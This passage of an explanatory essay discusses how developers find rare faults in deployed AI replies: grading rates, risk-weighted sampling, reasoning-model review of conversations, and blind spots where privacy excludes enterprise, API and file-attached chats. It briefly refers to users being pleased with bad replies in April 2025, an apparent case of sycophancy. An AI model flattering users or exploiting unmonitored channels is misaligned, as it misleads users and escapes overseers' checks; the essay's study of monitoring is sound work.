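In every row, users have received about 670,000 bad replies by the time the developer has ten examples. That number depends only on the share of replies the developer grades, so a rarer fault only takes longer to reach it. If each bad reply does a few cents of harm, 670,000 of them hardly matter, but at $900 each they do about $600 million of harm.

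For the two rarest faults, the effective latency is longer than the life of a version. Each new version may inherit the fault, because its developer has no examples to train on. Grading more replies would help a lot and need not be expensive. At one reply in 1,000, the developer would have ten examples after 10,000 bad replies, and even 20 grading requests for each sampled reply would add only 2% to the number of requests. (Each grading request may use more computing than an ordinary reply.)

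Developers can also look where faults are likely to be. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the estimates for the resulting bias. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to read conversations for signs that the user was not well served, including signs the user gave unknowingly. This should work best for faults that annoy or confuse people. It will probably work less well when people are pleased with a bad reply, as many were in April 2025, or believe a false one.

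For privacy reasons, the study of GPT-5.4 used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file. A fault that appears only when a company connects the model to its customer database would never turn up in such a sample, however long the version was in use. OpenAI would have to find it through other monitoring or hear about it from the customer.

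Outside researchers see even less, because the companies usually can't share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges. They can use public collections instead. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public set of chats that people agreed to release in 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to show which common faults are getting worse, but it is of little use for one-in-a-million faults, because 100,000 conversations would probably not contain one.
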